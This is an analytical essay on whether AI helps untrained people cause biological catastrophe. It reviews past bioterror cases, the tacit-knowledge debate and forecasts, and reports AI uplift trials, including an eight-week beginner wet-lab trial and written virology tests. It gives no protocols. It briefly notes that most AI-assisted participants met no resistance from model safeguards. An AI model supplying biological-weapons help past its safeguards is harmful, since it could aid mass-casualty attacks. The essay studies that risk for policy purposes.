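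In 2001, somebody mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had carried out the attack alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle where the material had come from.

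| Case | Money and people | Training | Casualties | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee poisonings, 1984 | Wealthy commune; a small group of plotters | Some medical training | 751 ill, none dead | The plotters only wanted people to miss an election |
| Aum's biological programme, early 1990s | Hundreds of millions of dollars; a small team | Some graduate study | None known | Weak science, bad management, secrecy |
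| Aum's chemical attacks, 1994–95 | The same wealth; a larger team | Graduate study | More than 20 dead, thousands injured | Technical failings; haste, because the sect expected a police raid |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | By the FBI's account, one man with a government laboratory | Decades of professional research | 5 dead, 17 others ill | A handful of letters, some of which warned the people who opened them |

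In these cases, more money did not mean more casualties. Aum's biologists had a fortune behind them and harmed nobody, while the anthrax letters apparently required only one employee who already had the skills and the workplace. If the FBI was right about the letters, long training inside a working institution mattered more than money. The evidence for this is weak, because the few cases differ in almost every respect, including what the attackers wanted. They were also all far smaller than a global catastrophe, which is usually defined as at least ten million deaths, more than 400,000 times the toll of Aum's chemical attacks.

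### What the documents left out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that a biological weapons programme can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail. She expanded the article into a book of the same name in 2014, after more than a decade of research. That research included two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan and interviews with people who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes.

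In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute in the Soviet programme designed a weapon and sent it to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. The plant's professional staff had extensive written protocols and samples, but they couldn't make the weapon until a team of the original designers came to work beside them. Production took five years, and adapting the process to the new site took three additional years of testing. Even then, the result differed from the original. If trained staff with state support couldn't work from the documents, someone who finds some of them online is unlikely to do better.

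She explains this by dividing tacit knowledge into several kinds. Some of it is personal, and a skilled scientist may not know that one of her habits is why an experiment works. Some belongs to a team, so no single member has all of it and most of it disappears when the team splits up. Some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A lone attacker can't have the team or organisational kinds. The sociologist Kathleen Vogel, who has collaborated with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, reached a similar view in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She criticised intelligence analysts for concentrating on equipment and publications and neglecting the people who have to make them work.

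In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) describe a controversial virology study from open science. The eight-page article that frightened governments took a large team in one place ten years of preparation and four years of research.

States have also achieved less with biological weapons than their budgets would suggest. The United States worked on them for almost three decades without producing one that suited its military doctrine. Iraq began with a reasonably strong scientific base but then replaced many of its scientists with party loyalists. Secrecy makes the work harder, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in 2012, because people in a covert programme can't freely share what they know. Aum lost know-how when it had to move its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. It also chose people for their devotion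 to the cause. Asahara eventually wondered whether Americans said biological weapons were easy to make in order to trick terrorists into wasting time on them.

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who has made similar arguments about nuclear weapons, admired Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book and called the lone terrorist with a weapon of mass destruction in his basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". But in the roundtable that Eden and colleagues published, he objected that the book never defines success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Hymans thinks it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s, so by her standard the programme was still struggling to make a weapon years after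 the leak.

An army wants a weapon that is reliable and predictable and spares its own troops, but people who only want mass death may not care about any of that. Hymans also points out that South Africa's programme, described in the book as a failure, achieved its leaders' main aim of supplying weapons for assassinations. The history is therefore good evidence that military biological weapons are hard to make, but weaker evidence that mass death is hard to cause.

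### Is inexperience a barrier?

In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak disputed the idea that attackers' inexperience keeps people safe, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They wrote it with four colleagues at SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological catastrophes, and the group has about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very unequal difficulty. A beginner can learn routine laboratory work in weeks or months, with written instructions and practice. Expert judgement, such as working out why an experiment has failed in a way that nobody has described before, takes years and usually a mentor. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they doubt that every attacker needs it, because they believe the simplest form of misuse requires only foundational skills.

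To show how common these skills are, they point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, including some in high school, enter an international engineering biology competition each year. Some teenagers have set up laboratories at home.

These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work. But nearly all the students learned it openly, with teachers to correct them and colleagues to ask. A would-be murderer can't describe his problem to a supervisor, although he could learn the basics honestly and turn to crime later. The figures also don't show whether basic skills are enough to cause a disaster. The argument that many people could cause one depends on that claim, but nobody will publish a demonstration of it because doing so would be dangerous.

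The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Jia and colleagues address whether a beginner can produce a pathogen. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a biological agent isn't yet a weapon, and most of the difficulties she describes come later, when people with different skills have to fit many stages of work together. A person could therefore learn everything that Jia and colleagues think is learnable and still not have what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would call a weapon.

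They disagree mainly about whether mass death requires all those later stages. Hymans's point about Sverdlovsk suggests it might not. They also disagree about how well a person working alone can notice and fix his own mistakes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says a beginner can't tell good AI advice from bad. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice was part of what held beginners back in a 2025 trial.

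The disagreement also affects how to interpret the rarity of attacks. If basic laboratory skills are enough, then a very large number of people could have carried out a biological attack at any time in recent decades, and almost none have. Lack of skill can't have stopped them, so they probably lacked the motive. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the rarity of attacks is weak evidence about motive, because even people who badly wanted to kill on this scale would mostly have failed. It is hard to argue both that the skills are easy to get and that many people are eager to use them for an attack, because it would then be very surprising that there have been so few.

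### Who would want to?

The philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote the article about the "doomsday button" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, has tried to work out who would press it. Most terrorists wouldn't. They want a territory, a revolution or a government's attention, and all of these require some survivors. Torres is interested in people for whom the end of humanity would be a success, and sorts them roughly as follows:

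- Apocalyptic believers think that the world must be destroyed before something better can replace it. Aum is the standard example.
- Some radical environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet and would like to cure it.
- Misguided moralists reason their way to extinction from an ethical theory. Somebody who believes that only the reduction of suffering matters might conclude that the surest way to end suffering is to end everyone who can suffer.
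- Idiosyncratic actors have private grievances against more or less everybody. One of the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 wrote in his journal that he wanted to kill all of mankind.

Torres also counts a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals among the agents that could destroy humanity, but that is a different problem from malicious people. The list shows how much the motives of such people vary. Deterrence might work on a few of them and argument on a few others, but neither would do much about an apocalyptic sect. The list doesn't show how many such people exist, and writing that you hate mankind is much easier than spending years on a project to kill everyone.

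People who want to cause mass death seldom have the competence to do it. Large projects need cooperation, and people who want everyone dead are rarely good at managing a team. Groups that can manage such projects usually have aims that a runaway epidemic would wreck. Philip Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, observes that terrorist organisations weigh time and cost, and can choose a cheap conventional attack on a known date over years of secret work that may fail. Someone working alone has no colleagues who might inform on him, but he also has nobody to supply the skills he lacks.

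Training may also filter out people who want to cause mass death. Suppose that one adult in 100,000 would seriously like to destroy humanity, but only one trained virologist in a million, because ten years of study under the eyes of colleagues deters or exposes most people with that wish. Righetti estimated that 89,000 people can engineer a virus. The expected number of them who also want to destroy humanity would be about 0.09, so there would probably be nobody. If a new tool gave the same ability to 10 million ordinary adults, the expected number would be 100. The number of people able to engineer a virus would have grown about 110-fold, while the expected number who also want to destroy humanity would have grown more than 1,100-fold.

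The two rates are invented, and the effect could run the other way, as it does in Righetti's estimate. Education does not reliably screen out attackers, since the Unabomber had a doctorate in mathematics and the FBI's suspect in 2001 was about as well trained as anyone alive. But the example shows why a tiny fraction that is harmless today might become dangerous.

Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an essay on why attacks are so rare, suggests that large economic shifts could leave more people disgruntled enough to be interested in biological weapons. Warnings may also encourage interest in these weapons. The roundtable quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who wrote that his organisation began to consider biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces the current version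 of that claim to an American commission, which had also given a date for the attack it feared.

### Two forecasts that came due

The commission was a bipartisan body, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, that Congress had set up to study the spread of weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. In its December 2008 report, *World at Risk*, the commission judged that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless countries acted decisively and with great urgency. It thought a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one.

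No attack of the kind the commission could have had in mind occurred during the five years. American law defines "weapon of mass destruction" so broadly that in April 2013 prosecutors charged one of the Boston Marathon bombers with using one, though his bombs were conventional explosives. That spring someone also mailed poison to President Obama, but it hurt nobody. The commission had worded its forecast so loosely that a determined defender could say either case fulfilled it.

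In January 2010 the same commission gave the US government an F for its readiness to respond to a biological attack. It evidently didn't think that decisive action had removed the danger, so the "unless" in its forecast doesn't explain why the forecast was wrong.

However, one failed forecast at slightly better than even odds proves little. A sceptic who gave such an attack a 5 per cent chance would have put the chance of five years without one at 95 per cent, and the commission would have put it at a little under 50. The sceptic would therefore have given the actual outcome only about twice the probability that the commission did. The forecast looks worse over a longer period. A chance of more than 50 per cent in five years is equivalent to about 13 per cent or more a year, and if that rate had continued, the chance of no attack between the end of 2008 and the end of 2026 would have been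 at most about 8 per cent. Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria during that period, but killed few people with them, and the commission was writing mainly about nuclear and biological weapons. No terrorist has yet killed large numbers of people with either.

The other forecast is a bet that Martin Rees made on the website Long Bets in 2002, shortly before he published *Our Final Century*. He predicted that one act of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause at least a million casualties within a six-month period starting before 2021. Casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side for $400, with the winnings to go to charity.

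Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and that governments would have no more success enforcing rules against it than they have with drug laws. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an essay the two men wrote together, Rees (2021) adds a comparison with finance, where one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains. Pinker, who had written two books about long declines in violence, poverty and disease, replied that people take pessimists seriously and dismiss optimists as naive, which distorts their sense of the odds. He said that doomsday predictions are easy to make and had all proved false, and he thought the odds were against any specific, extreme kind of event that had never happened. He also argued that few people want senseless destruction, that only a small fraction of them have the skill and discipline to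 bring it about, and that complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defectors or surveillance. Rees answered that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

COVID-19 then emerged before the bet's deadline and far exceeded its threshold. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. In the first week of January 2021, the two men agreed to postpone the decision. Most experts then favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but neither man thought the question was settled.

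Rees and Pinker adopted a rule from the forecasting site Metaculus (2020), which had asked whether at least two public health agencies would say before 2025 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men who thinks Rees was right, reported in December 2024 that they had agreed to the rule in 2022. He checked the 11 agencies on the question's list and found that most had expressed no view and one no longer existed. Metaculus resolved the question as "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won under the agreed rule.

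Neither man seems to have thought that this settled what happened. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory leak. Pinker, who won the bet, put the probability of a leak at 0.6, so he thought he should probably have lost. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explained that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, whereas a scientist should keep updating on all the evidence, and he agreed that winning "does not resolve the scientific question".

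The origin of Covid is still unresolved. Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA had come to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence and because of fresh analysis rather than new evidence, but still considered both explanations plausible. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that the available evidence leaned towards an animal source, but that it couldn't rule out a leak without data that China had not supplied. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, calculates odds that strongly favour a research-related origin, from facts such as the type of virus and the city where the outbreak began. The result depends on judgements about how surprising each fact would be under either explanation, and people disagree about those judgements. Politics has not helped settle the question, and IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents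 alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026) shows American officials still fighting over how the intelligence agencies reached their views.

We therefore don't know whether the disaster Rees feared and bet on has happened. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused nearly 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, enough for a global catastrophe by the 10-million standard. If the virus came from research, the catastrophe that people in the 2000s warned about has already happened once, by accident. That would support Rees's warning about error, but it would be very little evidence about lone fanatics, because the people responsible would have been trained scientists at a state institute.

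### How much comfort is the quiet record?

Leaving COVID-19 aside, no small group has killed even a hundred people with a biological weapon in the roughly forty years since the Oregon poisonings. If the risk had been the same every year, that record would mean it was very probably below about 7 per cent a year. But technology has been changing. If the yearly risk had doubled every decade, the same record would be compatible with a risk today of up to about 20 per cent a year, because most of the years without an attack would have come when the danger was small. Almost no experts think the risk is that high, but they must base their lower figures on something other than the absence of attacks. Pinker's rule that the odds are against anything unprecedented also assumes that the danger isn't changing.

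The reasons past attempts failed may be a better guide to future risk than the number of years without a catastrophe, because technology won't affect all of those reasons equally. AI wouldn't have made Shoko Asahara a better manager or let his followers in Aum Shinrikyo work in the open, but they might have used it to find out what they were doing wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they still couldn't have acted on the advice without years of practice together. If she is wrong, Aum's failure is much less reassuring than it has seemed since 1995, because the group had the intent and the money.

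## Does AI enable people without training to do dangerous biology?

Researchers first tested whether AI could help people plan an attack, because planning is much easier to study than laboratory work. In a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training asked chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. They had relevant information within an hour, but the exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether a search engine would have done as well. In January 2024, RAND published a study in which teams planned imaginary biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Specialists who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference. At about the same time, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave a similar test to 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised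 the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but either gain could have been due to chance. However, a plan that scores well on paper may still fail in a laboratory.

AI models soon became much better at biology. The Virology Capabilities Test, which appeared in 2025, contains practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong. An answer counts only if it picks out every true statement from a list and no false ones. A guess has a one in 16 chance of being right with four statements and one in 1,024 with ten, so low scores are normal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives the experts' average as 22 per cent. As mentioned earlier, a model beat 94 per cent of experts on this test, even on questions in their own specialities.

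AI companies could once rule out some dangers by showing that their models did worse than experts on such tests. A researcher explains in a personal essay published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that this argument stopped working once the models did better. But a high score didn't prove that the models were dangerous either, so someone had to test what beginners could do in a laboratory with their help.

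### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

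About four in five participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory that had everything they needed, as well as some items they didn't need. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and nobody could help them. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

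Together, the tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that can't copy itself. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
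|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues had announced in advance that the last row would be their main result. Five people completed the core tasks without AI, and four of the 77 people who had AI completed them. AI therefore didn't turn many beginners into competent virologists, though it may have helped some of those who failed.

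Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks without AI. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. If skill at producing the virus had been unrelated to skill at assembling DNA, about 2 per cent of the group would have completed all three tasks (12 per cent of 18 per cent). Three times as many did, presumably because the same able or persistent people did well at every task. A few beginners could evidently teach themselves a good deal of laboratory biology in two months from websites and videos, if somebody else supplied the laboratory.

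AI seemed to help most with growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average than the internet group, and needed fewer attempts. Experts had expected this task to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Even so, more than half of the internet group succeeded.

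Participants sent the models 23 prompts a day on average, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

### What nine successes can show

The trial had only nine successes in total, which is too few to conclude from the main result that AI made no difference. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. There were five successes without AI, so under the test that Hong and colleagues used, the improvement would have been significant only with at least 13 successes with AI. That would have meant a success rate of about 17 per cent with AI, compared with under 7 per cent without it.

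Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier. They assumed that about 19 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it, a gap that 153 participants would have been enough to detect. Because success was much rarer, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, which would mean raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

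The AI group succeeded 0.79 times as often as the internet group, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. They are not very compatible with the fivefold or tenfold increase that some people had feared.

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86 per cent probability that AI helps at all. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it applies to one task rather than the whole sequence. The researchers also hadn't planned the analysis in advance, so its result deserves less weight than one from a planned analysis.

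They also broke the work into 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task must have passed the first five, so one good participant is counted several times. When Hong and colleagues modelled how far people got in each task, the probability that AI had helped ranged from 81 to 96 per cent. The results fairly consistently suggest a modest benefit, mostly in getting started and making progress, and much less clearly in finishing.

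Among all participants, the difference between the groups in growing cells just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent succeeded with AI and 63 per cent without it, a significant difference. But this was one of four comparisons made in this subgroup. If AI had no effect and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one comparison giving a result at least this strong would be about 10 per cent. The result is plausible, especially as the AI group was also faster, but it isn't conclusive.

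A small trial can also suggest a benefit from AI that isn't real. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave a harmless three-day task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, and the paper's total for the group without AI after two attempts doesn't match its own counts. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and openly acknowledge its limits.

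Their most useful observations are about how the help went wrong. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based model they used in the final study did not seem to do this, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed their work.

### Better answers on a screen

Studies of written and computer-based work have found much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues gave beginners difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 per cent for people with only the internet and 17 per cent for people with AI, a little more than threefold higher. The paper reports that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy rates.

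On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, while experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22 per cent. Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert score. The comparison somewhat favoured the beginners, because the experts had between 15 and 30 minutes for each question, whereas the study was designed to give the beginners ample time. A beginner can also pass on a model's correct answer without understanding it or gaining an expert's ability to notice when something is wrong.

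Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered most of the written questions. Each alternated between working with AI and without it, so differences in ability between people don't explain the result. But ten people are too few to show how much the benefit varies across the population. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks.

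AI didn't help on one long virology problem, where people with it scored 53 per cent and people without it 58 per cent. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of AI's advantage because there was less to look for. If they are right, some of the large gains on other tasks came from finding relevant information rather than reasoning about it. The organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the virology problem, so the result is weak evidence either way.

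The models alone often did better than the people using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model by itself scored 49 per cent, while beginners with access to AI scored 25 per cent. People with AI did better than the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult short questions, scoring 28 per cent against 21, but some participants had found questions from that set online.

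Government researchers in Britain found a similar gain in written work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a test in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recreating a virus. The odds that their instructions were feasible were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described success as "almost five times more likely" with AI, but odds differ from probabilities. For example, odds 4.7 times as high could mean that the share of people who succeeded rose from 10 to 34 per cent, or from 50 to 82 per cent.

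These gains are in writing instructions, and the people who wrote them didn't have to follow them. The institute checked some AI-written instructions in a real laboratory to confirm that its scoring was sensible, which shows that such instructions can be correct. Hong and colleagues tried to find out whether a beginner could carry them out.

The institute has also run laboratory studies with beginners, and Transformer quotes its conclusion that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have AI (a wet lab is one where people work with liquids and living material). This may not contradict the trial in Cambridge. Beginners in that trial also succeeded at hard tasks with AI, but slightly more of those without AI completed the whole core sequence, so success with AI doesn't by itself show uplift.

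### Why the laboratory results were weaker

Rodriguez and colleagues went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that part of the problem was that the models often gave bad advice. A lack of hands-on skill is the more obvious explanation, since people can't acquire it by copying answers from a screen.

The DNA task began with a choice among pieces of DNA that the organisers had supplied, which required no manual skill. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, because the right pieces were among those they requested. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt, and found that only 33 had used the right pieces. Four of those had used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded.

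This changes how to interpret the low success rate. If 56 people had a workable plan and 12 succeeded, roughly four in five failed at the lab work. If only 29 had one, 41 per cent of them succeeded, and lab work was a smaller obstacle than it seemed. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 people would have succeeded if all had received good advice. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who worked out the right plan despite bad advice were likely to be better than average at the rest of the task too. Even so, a model that stopped making this mistake might raise the success rate considerably without improving anyone's lab skills.

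Part of the difficulty was in how people used the AI. Hong and colleagues note that the usual biology tests give a model expert questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, which details matter, or when an answer is wrong. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a picture would often have been the quickest way to explain what had happened. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not detectably better at growing cells. Those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking.

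People have the same trouble with medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people had to work out what was wrong in imaginary medical cases and what to do. Models alone identified relevant conditions in 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than people using any other source they chose. The models were already old when the study appeared, but the gap arose somewhere in the conversation between the person and the model, not from a lack of medical knowledge.

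Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which makes sense when the model is usually right and the user is usually wrong. In the DNA task, however, deference would often have led people to the wrong choice. A trained biologist can often tell when to defer, but a beginner mostly can't. Beginners need this skill less as models make fewer mistakes, because blindly trusting a reliable model works fairly well.

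The tests may also use cleaner data than people get in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, points out that older tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, so a model that does well with published images may do worse with blurred ones.

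### What newer models might change

Participants in the Cambridge trial began with models from the first half of 2025, and some received two newer ones before it ended. Companies released four leading models during the trial, according to the essay METR published. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, every model in the study was out of date.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models, so the best available evidence is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they give much better answers to badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which seems likely because the newer models fix two known causes of failure. But the size of the gain is unknown, and people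 who avoid one mistake may fail at the next step.

Other recent tests suggest that the models still have weaknesses in laboratory judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) asked AI agents to choose the next experiment for 20 decisions that working laboratories had faced. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the scoring criteria. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose what the laboratory had chosen. By adding a one-sentence hint, the researchers found that the models often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it, and a beginner would struggle to supply such a hint.

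This test measures whether the models agree with one laboratory's decisions, and other choices may sometimes have been reasonable. The decisions also came from research on new drugs and genes, where nobody knows the answer in advance. Someone repeating established work faces fewer decisions of that kind, so 41 per cent may understate how useful the models would be to them.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that even professional researchers, who use AI a great deal, benefit less from it in the laboratory than elsewhere. If people with years of training have found it hard to turn good advice into faster experiments, beginners probably will too, although beginners have more to learn from a chatbot about basic technique.

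Automation could remove the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents take a request in ordinary language, plan the experiment and run the equipment. The person making the request needs much less practical knowledge than before. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed, and the demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner concludes that the Shanghai study doesn't show that beginners can do dangerous work. The study does suggest that, in the long run, trials of beginners doing lab work by hand may measure the wrong thing. Beginners would then be limited by their access to such laboratories, whose operators could check who was requesting what.

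The METR essay, written by someone who helped run the Cambridge trial, favours running such trials about every six months. The first one cost 1.9 million dollars, less than the estimated 2.9 million for one of the well-known written tests, and took four people more than a year of full-time work. The essay describes the shortage of skilled organisers as a bigger obstacle than money. Judging by the success rates in the first trial, a repeat would need either several hundred people in each group to reliably detect a true improvement from 6 to 12 per cent, or somewhat easier tasks that more people can finish.

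### From a laboratory skill to a catastrophe

Even a large, clear effect in such a trial would not show that AI enables untrained people to cause a global catastrophe, because an attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project. They warn against concluding that participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project on their own. The virus was also harmless by design, and nobody had to work in secret.

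The participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks and weren't allowed to study the tasks at home, whereas a determined attacker could spend years. The trial also measured an average effect, and the average beginner isn't much of a threat with or without AI. The danger comes from the few who are unusually able, persistent and malicious, and a trial with nine successes provides almost no evidence of how much AI helps them.

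Small improvements can multiply if AI helps at every stage of a project. If a project has four independent stages and AI makes each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project becomes 3.8 times as likely to succeed. But if one stage remains practically impossible for a beginner, help with the other three makes no practical difference. The Cambridge trial can't show which case applies to the real world, because it tested only some of the stages, and the 1.4 figure is uncertain.

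Written tests are even further removed from doing dangerous biology. A beginner who uses AI to outscore a virologist on troubleshooting questions has better advice than before, and Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that more people now have access to rare knowledge. They add that AI may also be making tacit technical knowledge less of a barrier. Their study can't establish this because none of the participants did any laboratory work, and they acknowledge that it is an open question how their findings carry over to the laboratory. They also found that 90 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards, which matters much more if lack of information is the main thing holding people back.

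Parry and colleagues tried to measure how much the laboratory results should change estimates of the risk of a disaster. Before revealing the outcome of the Cambridge trial, they asked their 77 forecasters and experts to predict it. The median prediction was that 12 per cent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists made the least accurate predictions, at 30 and 40 per cent, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work was to learn. Forecasters with strong records but no special knowledge of biology came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent, though they too expected AI to help more than it did.

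Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance that humans would cause a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. An outbreak could count as major and still be far smaller than a global catastrophe.

Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the yearly risk if a 2026 trial found that 25 per cent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the estimated risk. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than the success rate, because the estimate includes accidents at professional laboratories and attacks by trained people, which don't depend on what beginners can do. If half of the beginners succeeded, the median estimate would be 1.3 per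 cent. These are experts' interpretations of hypothetical results, and the experts might be wrong about how beginners' success affects the risk, as most of them were wrong about the trial itself.

They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of people with AI would complete the core tasks if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from bad advice, so they may have attributed too much of it to the difficulty of the work.

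Security specialists seem more worried. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk that someone would develop a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. They saw its help to less skilled people and states as the chief threat. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected. Someone who believes AI will raise the yearly risk from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent could call that a meaningful increase and still expect no attack in any given year.

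## Does AI extend what trained scientists and states can do?

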